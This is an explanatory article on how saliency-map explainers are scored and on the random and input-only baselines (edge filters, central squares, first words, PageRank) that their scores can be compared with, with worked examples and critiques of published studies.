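# Random and non-random baselines for evaluating saliency explanations

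## Saliency maps, how they are scored, and the meanings of "baseline"

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to a machine-learning model when the model produced a particular output. The parts may be the pixels or patches of a photograph, the words of a sentence, or the edges of a graph. A high score is meant to show that the part had a large effect on the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the picture, so that a doctor can see, for example, which area of a scan led a network to report a tumour. The procedure that produces the map is called an explainer or, in the technical literature, a feature-attribution method. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it as a function that takes a model and an input and returns an importance score for every feature of the input.

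Dozens of explainers exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Anyone choosing among explainers therefore needs a way to score their maps and a baseline, which is another map whose score can be compared with theirs. The baseline is often a grid of random numbers, but sometimes it has more structure, such as the outlines of the objects in the photograph.

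### How the common explainers work

The simplest explainer is the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how fast a network's score for a class such as "dog" changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives all these rates, and the map keeps the largest absolute rate among each pixel's three colour channels. These maps look speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the speckle comes from rates that fluctuate sharply between images no person could tell apart. They therefore averaged the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

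Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Take a model with a single input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by means of integrated gradients. The user picks an "uninformative" input $x'$, typically a black image, and the method accumulates gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$:

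$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $i$ is one feature, such as a pixel. In the one-input example, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the input gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1. In general the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

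*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map was only 14 by 14 cells in two widely used networks of the time, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs at full image size.

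Two other explainers, occlusion and RISE, need no access to the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian and a ball, hiding the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the prediction to "tennis ball". *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaces the single square with thousands of random masks. It runs the model on each masked image and averages the masks, weighted by the model's class probabilities, so a pixel scores high if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Although the masks are random, the weights come from the model, so a RISE map is not a random baseline.

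### Faithfulness and the deletion test

People want any of these maps to be faithful, meaning that the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this requirement is shared but incomplete. They rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in one notation. Some test whether the map's scores predict how much the output will change. Others disturb the high-scoring parts and test whether the output drops. The rest keep those parts, or disturb everything else, and test whether the output avoids a drop.

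These measures can rank the same two maps in opposite orders, so a faithfulness score is specific to the test that produced it. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, either of which is enough for the network to classify it as "dog". A map that marks only one of them scores well if the test keeps the marked dog and hides the rest of the image, but badly if the test hides the marked dog, because the other one is still there.

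The deletion test removes the highest-scored parts first and records how far the output falls. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave it a general form for images. They divided each image into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the blocks by the map's scores. They then replaced the top block with random pixel values, ran the classifier again, and went on to the next block, for 100 blocks in all, or 15.7% of the image. If the map has found what the classifier relies on, the output should fall quickly. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which amounts to the mean drop in output:

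$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here, $f(x^{(0)})$ is the output on the intact image, $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after $k$ removals, and $L$ is the number of removals. Researchers then average the result over all test images.

Suppose a network gives an image of a dog a probability of 0.9. Removing the three top-scored patches one after another lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are drops of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 from the starting value, with a mean of 0.57. Removing three random patches in turn lowers the probability to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, for drops of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and a mean of 0.23. On this image, the map beats random removal by 0.33 (calculated from the unrounded means).

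The details vary between papers. The original formula of Samek and colleagues also counts the zero drop before anything is removed and divides by $L+1$, which would change the two figures to 0.425 and 0.175. The order of the maps stays the same, but the size of the gap changes. Petsiuk and colleagues continue until the whole image is removed and report the area *under* the curve, so a lower number is better. They also use an insertion test, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the top-scored pixels first, so a faster rise gives a better score.

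*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives a reason to prefer deletion: its early steps stay close to the image under study, while insertion starts far from it. It also notes that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread their scores out. Some of the difference between two explainers on either test may therefore come from how concentrated their maps are.

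### Localisation tests

A localisation test compares the saliency map with a region that ought to matter. The region may be an object that people outlined, or a feature that researchers planted in the data at a known position.

The usual measures come from Choe and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. Pick a threshold and mark every pixel whose score reaches it. *Pixel precision* is the share of the marked pixels that lie on the object. *Pixel recall* is the share of the object's pixels that the marking has caught. If a dog covers 20 patches out of 100, and 8 of the 10 patches above the threshold lie on the dog, then precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. Lowering the threshold until 40 patches qualify might catch 18 of the dog's 20, which raises recall to 0.9 and cuts precision to 0.45. *Pixel average precision* (PxAP) sums up the whole trade-off as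 the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$\mathrm{PxAP} = \sum_l \mathrm{Precision}(\tau_l)\left[\mathrm{Recall}(\tau_l) - \mathrm{Recall}(\tau_{l-1})\right]$$

where the $\tau_l$ are successive thresholds, from high to low. There are two ways to apply this to a dataset, as *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2021) sets out. One computes a PxAP for every image and averages them. The other pools the pixels of all images into a single curve, which gives large objects more weight.

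A cruder measure, the pointing game, uses only the highest point of the map. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the named category and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, averaged over categories.

Localisation tests are easy to run once the outlines exist, but they measure faithfulness only if the model used the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts "car" partly because of the road in the image. A map that correctly highlights the road then gets a lower score. Choe and colleagues make a related point about photographs of ducks, which contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so water can be better evidence for "duck" than feet are. In that case, no threshold on the evidence will separate the duck from the pond, even if we know exactly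 how strongly each patch is associated with the label.

### Why a score needs a comparison

Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because there is no record of what the model used, except where researchers have built the data or the model to provide one. Smilkov and colleagues gave this lack of ground truth as their reason for judging maps by eye. Wang and colleagues argue that an input with $d$ features has $d$ unknown importance scores but only one output to constrain them, so infinitely many maps are consistent with the same prediction.

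A deletion score doesn't fill the gap by itself. When the output falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence, or it may be that the damaged image looks like nothing the network met in training. Sundararajan and colleagues went through the empirical tests they could think of and found none that could separate three sources of a bad result: the damage done to the data, a fault in the model and a fault in the explainer. (This is why they turned to axioms instead.)

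The raw score also depends on factors unrelated to the explainer. Petsiuk and colleagues tested four explainers on two networks, and all four got better deletion scores on VGG16 than on ResNet50. Grad-CAM, for example, scored 0.109 on VGG16 and 0.123 on ResNet50, where lower is better. This is not evidence that the explainers were more faithful on VGG16, because a network with lower initial confidence will produce a smaller area under the curve whatever the map.

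Localisation scores have the same problem. In the dog example, random scores would have a precision of about 0.2 at every threshold, and so a PxAP of about 0.2, because the dog fills a fifth of the picture. If the dog filled three fifths, random scores would get about 0.6. In the pointing game of Zhang and colleagues, gradient maps from VGG16 scored 76.0% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, while always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. On COCO, a dataset of more crowded scenes, the gradient maps scored 37.1% and the centre 27.7%. The gradient maps' raw score was lower on COCO, but their margin over the centre was larger, at 9.4 percentage points compared with 6.5.

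Scoring a second map on the same images, with the same model and the same test, removes much of this variation. Samek and colleagues did this with randomly ordered blocks. With the same classifier, gradient maps beat the random order at first on images from the dataset used to train it, but fell below the random order on images from another dataset. A list of AOPC values without the random comparison would not have shown this. Random scores remain the most familiar comparison, though a map that ignores the model can often beat them too.

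### Three things called "baseline"

Besides this comparison map, "baseline" has two other meanings in the same literature. In work on integrated gradients, a baseline is the input from which the explainer starts. Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a black image or, with text, an all-zero word vector, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines it as an uninformative input to which the model gives a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey list other choices, including the average of the data, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training set. The explainer uses this kind of baseline to calculate the map, so changing the baseline can change the map.

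In its other sense, a baseline is what replaces the removed parts of an image during a test. *Making Sense of Dependence*, for example, uses the word for the black image from which its insertion test starts. Petsiuk and colleagues describe problems with both plain and blurred replacements. Pixels restored to a plain canvas can form an oval that the classifier mistakes for a balloon, while blurring a small region removes too little, since a good classifier can fill in the detail from the surroundings. The choice can also change which explainers score better. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching from blur to the average colour reversed the advantage of one family of explainers.

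All three can appear in a single experiment. Suppose a researcher tests integrated gradients on a photograph of a black dog. The explainer starts from a black image, the test paints removed patches black, and the researcher compares the result with random removal. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that is already black, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, and painting that pixel black during the test changes nothing. So if the network recognises the dog by its black fur, the map omits the fur and the deletion test cannot detect the omission. If a paper says only that it "used a black baseline", the reader cannot tell whether it means the explainer's starting image or the colour painted over removed patches.

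From here on, *baseline* means only a comparison map that an explainer's map has to beat. The input from which integrated gradients and similar methods start is the *reference input*, and whatever replaces a removed part during a test is the *fill value*, even where papers call either one a "baseline". A *random baseline* is a map of random scores, usually independent for each pixel or word. A *non-random baseline* has real structure, such as edges or the usual position of objects, but lacks the information that the explainer is supposed to add. It is *model-independent* if it is computed without the model being explained, as with a map that always peaks at the centre of the image.

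## What a random baseline tests and what it misses

A random baseline makes every possible ranking of a photograph's patches equally likely, regardless of what the photograph shows or which model is being explained. Comparing an explainer with this baseline tests a null hypothesis, or assumption of no effect: the explainer's patch scores are unrelated to anything in the input, so shuffling them would make no difference on average. The researcher rejects this hypothesis if the explainer's mean evaluation score is too high to be explained by chance.

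A saliency map can beat a random baseline for several reasons. Its scores may track how much the model relies on each patch, but they may also track edges, bright colours or closeness to the middle of the frame. Any of these can beat shuffled scores in a localisation test, because objects tend to have more edges than sky and to sit near the middle. They can also beat shuffled scores in a deletion test. A network trained to recognise dogs usually depends on the dog, so if a map marks the dog for any reason, deleting the highest-scoring patches first removes the evidence early and the output falls quickly.

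A saliency map depends on the model if changing the model while keeping the photograph fixed would change the map. Comparing the map with random scores doesn't test this, because the comparison varies only the map and keeps the model and photograph fixed. It therefore can't distinguish an explainer that uses the model from an edge detector, which ignores the model.

### A worked example on a 10 by 10 grid

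Divide each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and suppose that the object always fills a square of 4 by 4, or 16 cells. Each map marks its 16 highest-scoring cells, and its precision is the share of those that lie on the object. For a random map, the number $X$ of marked cells on the object follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$E[X] = 16 \times \frac{16}{100} = 2.56, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[X] = 16 \times 0.16 \times 0.84 \times \frac{100-16}{100-1} \approx 1.82$$

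Dividing by the 16 marked cells gives an expected precision of 0.16 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.82}/16 \approx 0.084$ for a single photograph. The mean over 400 photographs has a standard error of $0.084/\sqrt{400} \approx 0.0042$.

Now suppose an explainer averages 0.18 over those 400 photographs. This is 4.7 standard errors above chance, and random maps would do as well about once in a million tries. But the explainer marks an average of 2.88 object cells per photograph, compared with 2.56 for random marking, a gain of about a third of a cell. More photographs would make the result more statistically significant but would not increase the gain.

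A non-random baseline could be a fixed square of 4 by 4 cells in the middle of the grid, the same for every photograph and every model. If the object is exactly centred, the square has a precision of 1.0. If the object is one cell across and one cell down from the centre, the two still share 3 by 3 cells, so the precision is 9/16, or 0.56. The square easily beats the explainer in both cases.

The central square has an advantage even if photographers don't centre their subjects. A 4 by 4 object that must fit inside the frame has 49 possible positions. Only one of them covers a given corner cell, while 16 cover any given cell in the central square, so the middle is more likely to contain the object even if all 49 positions are equally common. The table gives the expected precision of three maps that use neither the photograph nor the model.

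| Map | Centred object | Object one cell off, diagonally | Average over all 49 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 random cells | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 by 4 square placed at random inside the grid | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Fixed central square | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Real photographs are closer to the left of this table than one might hope, as the centre's high score in the pointing game suggests.

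Another difficulty, shown in the middle row, is that "random" can mean several things. Grad-CAM and similar explainers produce blobs, which tend to hit or miss an object as a whole. A randomly placed 4 by 4 square that wraps around the edges of the grid is equally likely to cover any cell, so its expected precision is again 0.16, but the standard deviation per photograph is 0.22 instead of 0.084. Against such squares, a mean of 0.18 over 400 photographs is only 1.8 standard errors above chance. Whether the explainer has convincingly beaten chance therefore depends on which random maps the researcher chose.

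### Does chance differ from the area fraction?

Scattered random cells score 0.16 in the example because the object fills 16% of the grid. Researchers often use this area fraction as the chance level instead of generating random maps. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, argue that this substitution gives the wrong number. They studied networks that use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Their overlap score is the fraction of a map's high-scoring region that lies inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. They scored random maps the same way and got means of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children.

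A chance level matters here because it can reverse a comparison. For one of the two networks, a convolutional one, the maps reached 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times chance on children. Multiplying back gives raw overlaps of about 0.69 and 0.58. The raw score is thus better for adults and the ratio is better for children. (Subtracting chance instead of dividing by it favours the adults again, by 0.52 to 0.46.)

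It is much less clear that 0.164 and 0.124 differ from area fractions. Random scores drawn independently for each cell must have an expected precision equal to the area fraction. Han and Kim reason that the network's own grid imposes a spatial structure on saliency maps, and that this structure remains even when a map has no information about the input. That is a fair description of saliency maps, but not of independent random scores. Expected precision equals the area fraction even without independence, as long as every cell is equally likely to be marked and the number of marked cells doesn't depend on where the object is. The wrapping square meets this condition and scores 0.16. The square that must stay inside the grid covers the middle more often, so it scores 0.33 on a centred object.

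The two measured levels look like area fractions. The scoring used a 7 by 7 grid, and eight of its 49 cells make up 0.163 of the area and six make up 0.122, very close to the measured levels. Han and Kim also explain the difference between the groups by area, saying that the child's ventricle takes up a smaller share of the grid. They don't report the actual area fractions, which would confirm or rule out this interpretation.

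What might rescue the claim is their statement that the random maps had "the same support" as the real ones, a phrase they leave undefined. In mathematics, the support of a map is the set of places where it isn't zero. There are at least three ways to read the phrase:

- The random map has as many non-zero cells as the real map, but in random places. The expected precision is then still the area fraction.
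- The random map uses exactly the cells that the real map marked. It would then get roughly the explainer's own score, which is several times higher than the levels they measured.
- The random map stays within some permitted region, such as the fan-shaped part of the frame that contains the ultrasound picture. If the fan covered 35 of the 49 cells and the ventricle 7, chance would be 7/35, or 0.20, while the ventricle's share of the whole grid would be 0.14.

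Only the last reading produces a real departure, and even then chance is an area fraction with a different denominator.

The shortcut can also go wrong for a more mundane reason. Han and Kim counted a cell as part of the ventricle if more than 20% of it fell inside the expert's outline. An outline that covers a quarter of each of four neighbouring cells has the area of one cell but counts as four. Measuring the area on the original outline would therefore give a chance level that is too low for the grid. Running random maps through the actual scoring code avoids this mistake, which is a good reason to follow their advice even if their theoretical argument for it fails.

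The choice of chance level affects their comparison of the two networks. They report that the other network, a video transformer, averaged 3.55 times chance on adults over three training runs. The overlaps they list for those runs average 0.497, which is 3.0 times the chance level of 0.164. To get 3.55, chance would have to be about 0.14. Perhaps they measured chance separately for that network, but the paper gives only one figure for adults. If chance were 0.164 for both networks, the convolutional one would lead by 39% instead of the 18% they report.

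Overlap well above chance also doesn't show that a network used the ventricle, since Han and Kim found such overlap even when replacing the ventricle hardly changed the prediction.

### What random baselines catch

None of this makes random baselines useless. They catch explainers that fail outright, and they expose scores that rise for reasons unrelated to the explainer. The best demonstration comes from text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of reviews. They used six datasets, and tested each trained model on reviews of the kind it had learned from and on two other kinds. This gave 18 pairs of training and test data. On each pair they compared random word scores with five explainers:

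- attention, the weight that the network's attention mechanism gives each word
- scaled attention, the same weight multiplied by its gradient
- input times gradient
- integrated gradients
- DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

One of their measures, normalised comprehensiveness, is a deletion test for words. They masked the top-scored 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell each time. They then divided these drops by the drop from blanking out the entire text. A score of 0.27 means that masking the words caused, on average, 27% of the drop caused by blanking out the whole review.

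The researchers had expected explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the scores often went up. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, DeepLift scored 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 0.23 on IMDB film reviews. Random scores also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's margin over random was 0.04 on all three datasets. The apparent improvement came entirely from the model and the texts. Without the random baseline, DeepLift would have seemed to work better on data the model had never seen.

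In other cases, most methods did little or no better than random scores. For a model trained on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry products, random scores reached 0.27. Attention reached 0.22, DeepLift 0.25, input times gradient 0.27, integrated gradients 0.29 and scaled attention 0.51.

Across all 18 pairs, there were 90 comparisons between the five explainers and random scores on this measure. The explainers failed to beat random scores in 12 of them, counting ties at two decimal places as failures. DeepLift accounts for eight of the 12. All 12 involved models trained on Amazon reviews, which chose among three classes instead of two, and three occurred on the kind of reviews the model was trained on. Unfamiliar text therefore can't fully explain the failures, so it makes sense to run the comparison on familiar data as well.

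Chrysostomou and Aletras sensibly recommend using an explainer on text from a new domain only if it beats random scores there. They go too far in suggesting that a larger margin over random means a more faithful explanation. For example, an explainer could use a fixed list of words such as "excellent", "awful" and "refund", scoring every listed word 1 and every other word 0. Sentiment classifiers generally depend on such words, so the list would probably beat random scores by a good margin on most of them. But it would give the same scores to a given text for every classifier, including one that had learned to classify reviews by their length.

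Beating random scores is therefore a weak requirement that a good map should usually meet. Some metrics rank random maps highly, so a failure may reflect a flaw in the metric. In the photograph with two dogs, a map that correctly marks one dog can also do badly in a deletion test. A failure is still a reason to investigate and, in most practical settings, not to show the map to anyone in the meantime.

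### A harder opponent on the same test

How weak a requirement it is to beat a random baseline depends partly on how many parts the explainer can choose from. In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) made tiny changes to short music excerpts so that a network that detects singing would change its answer. They divided each excerpt's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, into 20 rectangles. In one experiment, they altered a single rectangle, which was enough to change the answer, and checked whether an explainer called LIME could find it. LIME hides random combinations of parts and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. It picked the right rectangle in fewer than half of the cases. A random guess is right 5% of the time, so an explainer could be right 40% of the time, eight times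 as often as chance, and still miss the altered rectangle in most cases.

In another experiment, they let the changes spread over the whole excerpt and replaced random choice with a stronger rule, which picked the rectangles where the recording had changed the most. They then added only the chosen changes to the clean recording and counted how often the network's answer flipped. With three rectangles, LIME's choices flipped 32% of answers from "singing" to "no singing" and 41% in the other direction. The simple rule did better for almost any number of rectangles. In a parallel experiment on photographs, the explainers did at least as well as the simple rule.

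The rule has an unfair advantage because it compares the altered recording with the original, while LIME uses only the altered one. The changes also came from an attack that used the network's gradients, so their size carries some information about the network. LIME's loss to the rule shows that a user with both recordings would have done better to subtract one from the other, but it doesn't show that LIME's maps don't depend on the network.

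### Random guessing about a model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular explainers can fail to improve on random guessing. People often cite this theorem against saliency methods. Random guessing here means answering a question about the model without looking at the model, for example by flipping a coin, rather than producing a random map.

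A typical question is whether a loan applicant's predicted chance of approval would go up or down if one feature, such as their income, rose slightly. The user sees only the explainer's scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis in question. The theorem is that, for any rule the user might follow,

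$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit.

The result holds under three conditions, two of which are that the explainer is complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input (or from the average output, if there are many reference inputs). Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the score the explainer would give it for its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

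The feature must also be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs must lie outside the small range in question. A black reference image normally does. Finally, the family of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, but linear models, which most explainers describe correctly, do not.

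A single feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Let the input be 1 and the reference input 0. Model A's output equals the feature, so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and beyond. Model B's output also starts at 0 but rises faster, reaches 1.2 when the feature is 0.8, and then falls, passing through 1 when the feature is 1. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A user who sees only the score can't tell which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours the user might want to tell apart.

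This worst-case result doesn't show whether trained networks resemble the awkward pairs. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to infer which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were about as good as guessing. However, the image test concerned small changes to individual pixels, while people mostly use saliency maps to find regions.

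The theorem doesn't imply that integrated gradients will do worse than random scores in a deletion test. In the example, deleting the feature by setting it to 0 lowers the output by exactly 1 in both models, which matches its score of 1. The score correctly measures the effect of deletion but gives no information about the effect of small changes. To study small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model.

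## Baselines computed from the input alone

Researchers can compute a baseline from the photograph, sentence or graph without running the model, and it is harder to beat than random scores. For a given input, this baseline produces the same map whatever the network or its answer. If an explainer does no better, the user could have had an equally good map without it.

| Input | Baseline | What gets the highest scores | What an explainer must do to beat it |
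|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Sobel edge filter | sharp changes in brightness | more than mark contrast |
| Image | salient-object map | the object that stands out | more than find the main object |
| Text | first words | the opening of the text | more than favour a position |
| Graph | target node | the node whose label the model predicts | add something to the node's own features |
| Graph | whole neighbourhood | everything that can affect the prediction | pick out a useful part |
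| Graph | PageRank | well-connected nodes | more than favour hubs |

### Edges and salient objects

The Sobel filter dates from 1968 and measures how sharply the brightness changes around each pixel. It uses two small grids of weights, called kernels:

$$K_x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

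Each kernel is centred on a pixel and gives a weighted sum of the nine pixels under it. The first kernel gives the change from left to right, $G_x$, and the second gives the change from top to bottom, $G_y$. The pixel's score is the gradient magnitude, $G = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$.

Suppose an object has a brightness of 80 and the background has a brightness of 20. At the object's top left corner, the nine pixels are

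$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 20 & 20 \\ 20 & 80 & 80 \\ 20 & 80 & 80 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right column contributes 20 + 2 × 80 + 80 = 260 and the left column 20 + 2 × 20 + 20 = 80, so $G_x$ is 180. $G_y$ is also 180, which makes the score about 255. The score is 240 along a straight side of the object and 0 in its interior, where all nine pixels are equal.

If this object is a plain square of 4 by 4 cells in the middle of the 10 by 10 grid from the previous section, and each cell is a pixel, the edge filter scores the square's four corner cells highest. The next 16 cells tie at 240, eight just inside the outline and eight just outside. If the map marks the top 16 cells and breaks ties at random, an average of ten lie on the object, for a precision of 0.63. Randomly chosen cells average 0.16, so the edge filter gets almost four times the chance level without using a model. It would do worse on a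 dog in front of a bookshelf, because the shelves have edges too.

A salient-object detector is a neural network trained to mark whatever stands out in a photograph. Unlike an edge map, its output covers the inside of an object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a detector called PoolNet as a baseline for explanations of an image classifier. PoolNet's maps don't depend on the classifier, but the detector builds on a network trained on ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs that the classifier learned from, so the two may favour similar regions.

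### Matching area and smoothness

The explainer's map and the baseline should mark areas of the same size. If the explainer marks 16 cells, the edge map should also mark its top 16. Some tests use the scores themselves or many thresholds. For these, the researcher can give the baseline's top-ranked pixel the explainer's highest score, the next pixel the second highest, and so on, so that both maps contain the same scores in different places.

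Smoothness has to be matched separately. Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid and enlarges it, so a fair edge map should average the edge scores within each coarse cell and enlarge the result by the same method. For other explainers, one can blur the edge map until neighbouring pixels are as strongly correlated as they are in the explainer's map. The blurring has to come before the scores are copied, because it would change the copied values.

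This can change whether an explainer beats the baseline. If each cell's edge score in the example is replaced with the average over the 3 by 3 block around it, the 12 cells just inside the outline rank first, followed by the eight just outside. The top 16 therefore include 12 object cells, and precision rises from 0.63 to 0.75. An explainer with a precision of 0.70 would score above the raw edge map but below the blurred one.

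### Simple baselines for text and graphs

For text, the simplest baseline marks as many words as the explainer does, starting from the first. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, tried this on a linear classifier of film reviews with a "First Word" rule, which always highlights the opening word. They compared it with Anchors, a published explainer that looks for conditions under which the prediction mostly stays the same, and with a rule that highlights the word with the largest weight in the classifier. This last rule uses the classifier's weights directly, so it gives a rough upper bound.

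One measure, sufficiency, is the probability that another review to which the explanation also applies gets the same predicted label. First Word, which ignores the model, scored 0.48, Anchors scored 0.61, and the ceiling, which uses the model's weights, scored 0.71. Anchors thus covered a little over half the distance between First Word and the ceiling. But the first word of a film review is a weak baseline. The same baseline would probably be much harder to beat on news reports, which tend to put the main facts first.

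Dasgupta and colleagues also tried highlighting the entire review, a trivial baseline that exposed a quirk of their measure. This explanation is perfectly sufficient by definition, since identical reviews get identical labels, but it scored 0. Their estimator assigns 0 to any explanation that applies to only one review in the sample, and no two reviews were the same.

Graph neural networks predict a node's label by passing information along edges. In a network with three layers, information can arrive from up to three steps away, and this neighbourhood is called the receptive field. One simple baseline is the target node alone, and another is the whole receptive field. (The second depends on the number of layers, so it uses a little knowledge of the model, though none of its trained weights.)

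*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) used both to check a popular localisation test. The test data consist of a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached. The network has to predict whether a node is the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or lies outside one. Researchers usually take the house as the correct explanation. The paper compared the entropy associated with each candidate explanation, a measure of uncertainty for which lower values are better.

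| Part of the graph | Top nodes | Shoulder nodes | Bottom nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| House (supposed correct answer) | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Target node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

Of the house, the target node alone and the whole neighbourhood, the house is clearly the best only for bottom nodes. For top nodes it barely improves on the target node alone, and for shoulder nodes the whole neighbourhood does slightly better. These are averages without a measure of spread, so a gap of 0.03 may be due to chance. But for shoulder nodes, smaller shapes such as the square under the roof also led to correct predictions with similarly low entropy. An explainer that marks only the square could therefore score lower for omitting edges that the network doesn't need.

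A centrality score ranks nodes by how well connected they are. PageRank, the best-known one, gives each node the share of time that a random walker would spend there:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{PR(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $\deg(u)$ is the number of edges at $u$. The walker follows an edge with probability $d$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random node. In a chain of three nodes, the middle one scores 0.49 and each end scores 0.26. An edge's score can be the sum of the scores of the two nodes it connects. If the explanation is for a single node's label, every jump can go to that node instead of a random one, so that the score also reflects closeness to it.

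Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested graph explainers in *GInX-Eval* by removing the top-scored edges from the graphs, training the network further on the reduced graphs, and measuring how far its accuracy fell. In most cases the explainers did no better than random edge scores. The comparison also included the supposed correct explanations and their inverse, but no centrality score, so an explainer that beat random scores could have done so by favouring hubs.

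### Saliency maps that resemble edge maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made the edge comparison well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They placed common explainers' maps for an ImageNet classifier next to the output of an edge detector on three photographs. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and from its variants. These maps also hardly changed when the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones.

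In another comparison, Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and ran the explanation methods again. Guided backpropagation produced much the same saliency map as before. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because a person who sees the outline of a bird may take it as the reason the network classified the image as a bird, although an edge detector would have produced the same outline.

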